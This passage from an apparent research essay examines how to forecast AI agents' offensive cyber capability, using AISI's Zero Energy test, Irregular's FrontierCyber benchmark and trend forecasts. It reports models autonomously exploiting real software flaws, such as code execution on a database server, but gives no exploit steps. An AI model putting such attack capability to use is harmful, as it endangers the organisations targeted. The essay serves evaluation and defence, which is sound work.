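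Fair comparisons also require a record of the information each forecast used. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a simulation that forecasts Austria's growth from the previous year's table of trade between industries. The paper notes that Poledna's model also uses quarterly accounts and predictors from outside the simulation, which help it in crisis years. The equivalent in misuse forecasting would be basing one forecast on an up-to-date survey of firms' defences and another on only a sandbox score.

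Misuse researchers have far less data than these economic forecasters had. Poledna and colleagues used national accounts, census data, government statistics and records of the number and size of businesses. Wiese and colleagues added household surveys and company accounts. To simulate attacks on a country's firms in similar detail, researchers would need a census of the systems and defences those firms use, and regular counts of attempted attacks, including failures. Statistics offices publish growth figures every quarter, good or bad, so ten years provide 40 outcomes per country, whereas the ARTEMIS study covered one network and a handful of agents.

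### Forecasts of sandbox scores

AI researchers have made checkable forecasts, but mostly about test scores. Later models exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month doubling trends that AISI had estimated. This was not a failed forecast, because AISI had described the curve behind its doubling times as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But anyone who extended either trend to plan defences would have expected slower progress than occurred.

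Nobody can say precisely how much slower, because AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks was too easy to measure the limit of Mythos Preview's ability, which is needed to check the forecast. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

Zero Energy was meant to provide such a test, and AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The Straits Times reported that, according to AISI, it was solved "the first time we used it". AISI gave no probability with its forecast, so the forecast's Brier score can't be calculated. If AISI had put the chance of a solution in 2026 at 10%, the score would be 0.81 ((0.1 − 1)²). At 40%, it would be 0.36.

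The router fault complicates this result because it gave the models a head start. AISI's forecast was about a harder test, which the models might have failed. Still, the failed forecast fits a pattern. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept revising its forecasts upwards. Since the revisions all went in the same direction, AISI was probably giving too much weight to the past trend.

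Sudden jumps are particularly hard to forecast from a trend. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted that they would stay near zero. If each hard task needs several skills at once, progress in one skill may not affect the score until the others are good enough. Testing the skills separately might therefore give an earlier warning.

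Forecasts of AI progress can also be too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded numerical predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote for AI progress from 2025 to 2027. They found that progress on measured quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and revised this to about 75% in July. The result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had reasons for preferring the lower figures, but choosing the scoring rule in advance would have removed any doubt that the results influenced the choice.

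One forecast about Zero Energy has yet to be tested. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level of capability during 2027. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, an open-weight model would solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. The lag was closer to seven months on AISI's cyber ranges and may not hold for the latest jumps in capability, so a careful forecaster would use a wider interval.

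The forecast also needs a definition of success. AISI plans to correct the router fault in the next version of Zero Energy, so a model could solve the old version and fail the new one. A forecaster could define success as solving the December 2026 version in at least five of ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

Even a perfect record on such forecasts would not show that anyone can predict how often real attacks succeed. To forecast next year's real success rate, an evaluator has to predict the sandbox score and then convert it, and either step can go wrong. On the invented curve from the previous section, an agent that scores 80% in the sandbox would succeed in 53% of real attacks when directed by a novice against targets with no active defenders. An evaluator who had predicted a sandbox score of 50% would have estimated 27%, even if the curve was right.

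### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* comes closer to a test on real targets. Agents attack real phones, databases, hosted services and other systems, generally with their normal protections in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Every model starts from the same position with the same goal, and proves success by recovering a hidden value it can reach only by breaking the system's security.

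Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be because nobody knows in advance how a target will be breached. It rates the challenge as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite before any model attempts it. The rating takes into account the programming language, how thoroughly others have searched the system for flaws, how many steps an attack will probably need and how strong the protections are. Irregular later checks the ratings against the models' results.

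Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Difficulty predicted before the run | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The ratings correctly separated the Elite challenges from the rest, and GPT-6 Astra did best on the Easy ones. But it solved more Hard challenges than Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. Irregular does not give the number of challenges at each level. If there were 60 at each, chance could easily explain a gap of nine percentage points between Medium and Hard. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the Easy challenges. That model may have been limited by factors other than those that make a target look easy to an expert.

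Irregular recommends reading results across the whole set because any single rating may be wrong. It can also use the results to improve the ratings, but would then need new challenges to test the revised ratings.

The results also show why a nearly perfect score on a simpler test is a poor basis for forecasting. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. From that 6-point gain and the 15-point gain on exploitation tasks, a forecaster would have had little reason to expect the number of solved FrontierCyber challenges to rise about 2.5-fold. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, the average success rate rose about 2.2-fold, from 27% to 59%, which is much closer to the change on real systems. This suggests that long tasks predict better than short ones, but two models are too few to confirm it.

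Testing later models on real systems is also difficult because the systems change. A software update may fix a flaw, or a published report may reveal one that earlier models had to find themselves. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. To test a forecast about a new model, an evaluator must rerun the old model alongside it, since results from three months earlier may come from an easier or harder test.

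Some successes on FrontierCyber clearly matter outside the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system and used it to run its own code on the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest, so the exploit would have worked against any vulnerable server an attacker could reach. In another case the model ran code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Agents in FrontierCyber also do not yet face the risk of detection. The results are therefore good evidence of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in real products, but weaker evidence of whether it could complete an attack on an organisation whose staff respond to alerts.

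### New methods and forewarned defenders

A predictor fitted to old attacks can fail when a new model attacks differently, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy when they ran experiments and built their own tools. Suppose keeping software up to date halved the success rate of the weaker agents used to fit the predictor, because those agents relied on known flaws. Updates would do much less against an agent that finds new flaws. Testing the predictor on held-out later models can reveal such a change only after a model with the new method exists.

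Evaluators can watch for signs that a forecast goes beyond the data used to build it, such as a sandbox score higher than any in that data or a tactic that appears in no earlier transcript. Either would be a reason to widen the forecast's interval or withhold a numerical forecast until new live tests are available. Evaluators would have to use judgement to decide how much to widen the interval, because the old data contain no examples of the new behaviour.

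A published forecast can also change the outcome. After Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. Suppose an evaluator correctly forecasts that an agent would succeed at 30% of firms, and the warning leads half of all firms to improve their defences, cutting the success rate at those firms to 10%. The agent then succeeds at 20% of firms overall, so the forecast looks too high. Publicity about a model's abilities could also attract more skilled attackers, which would make the forecast look too low.

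The evaluator can reduce this problem by making the forecast conditional on defences, for example "30% at firms that take more than a week to install updates", and recording each firm's defences at the time of the attack. Checking the forecast only against firms that ignored the warning is less reliable, because they may have been easier targets from the start. Running the agent against copies of the networks saved before the warning would show whether the original forecast was right for those copies. Keeping the forecast secret until after the attacks would give a cleaner test, but would leave firms exposed to a danger the evaluator knew about.
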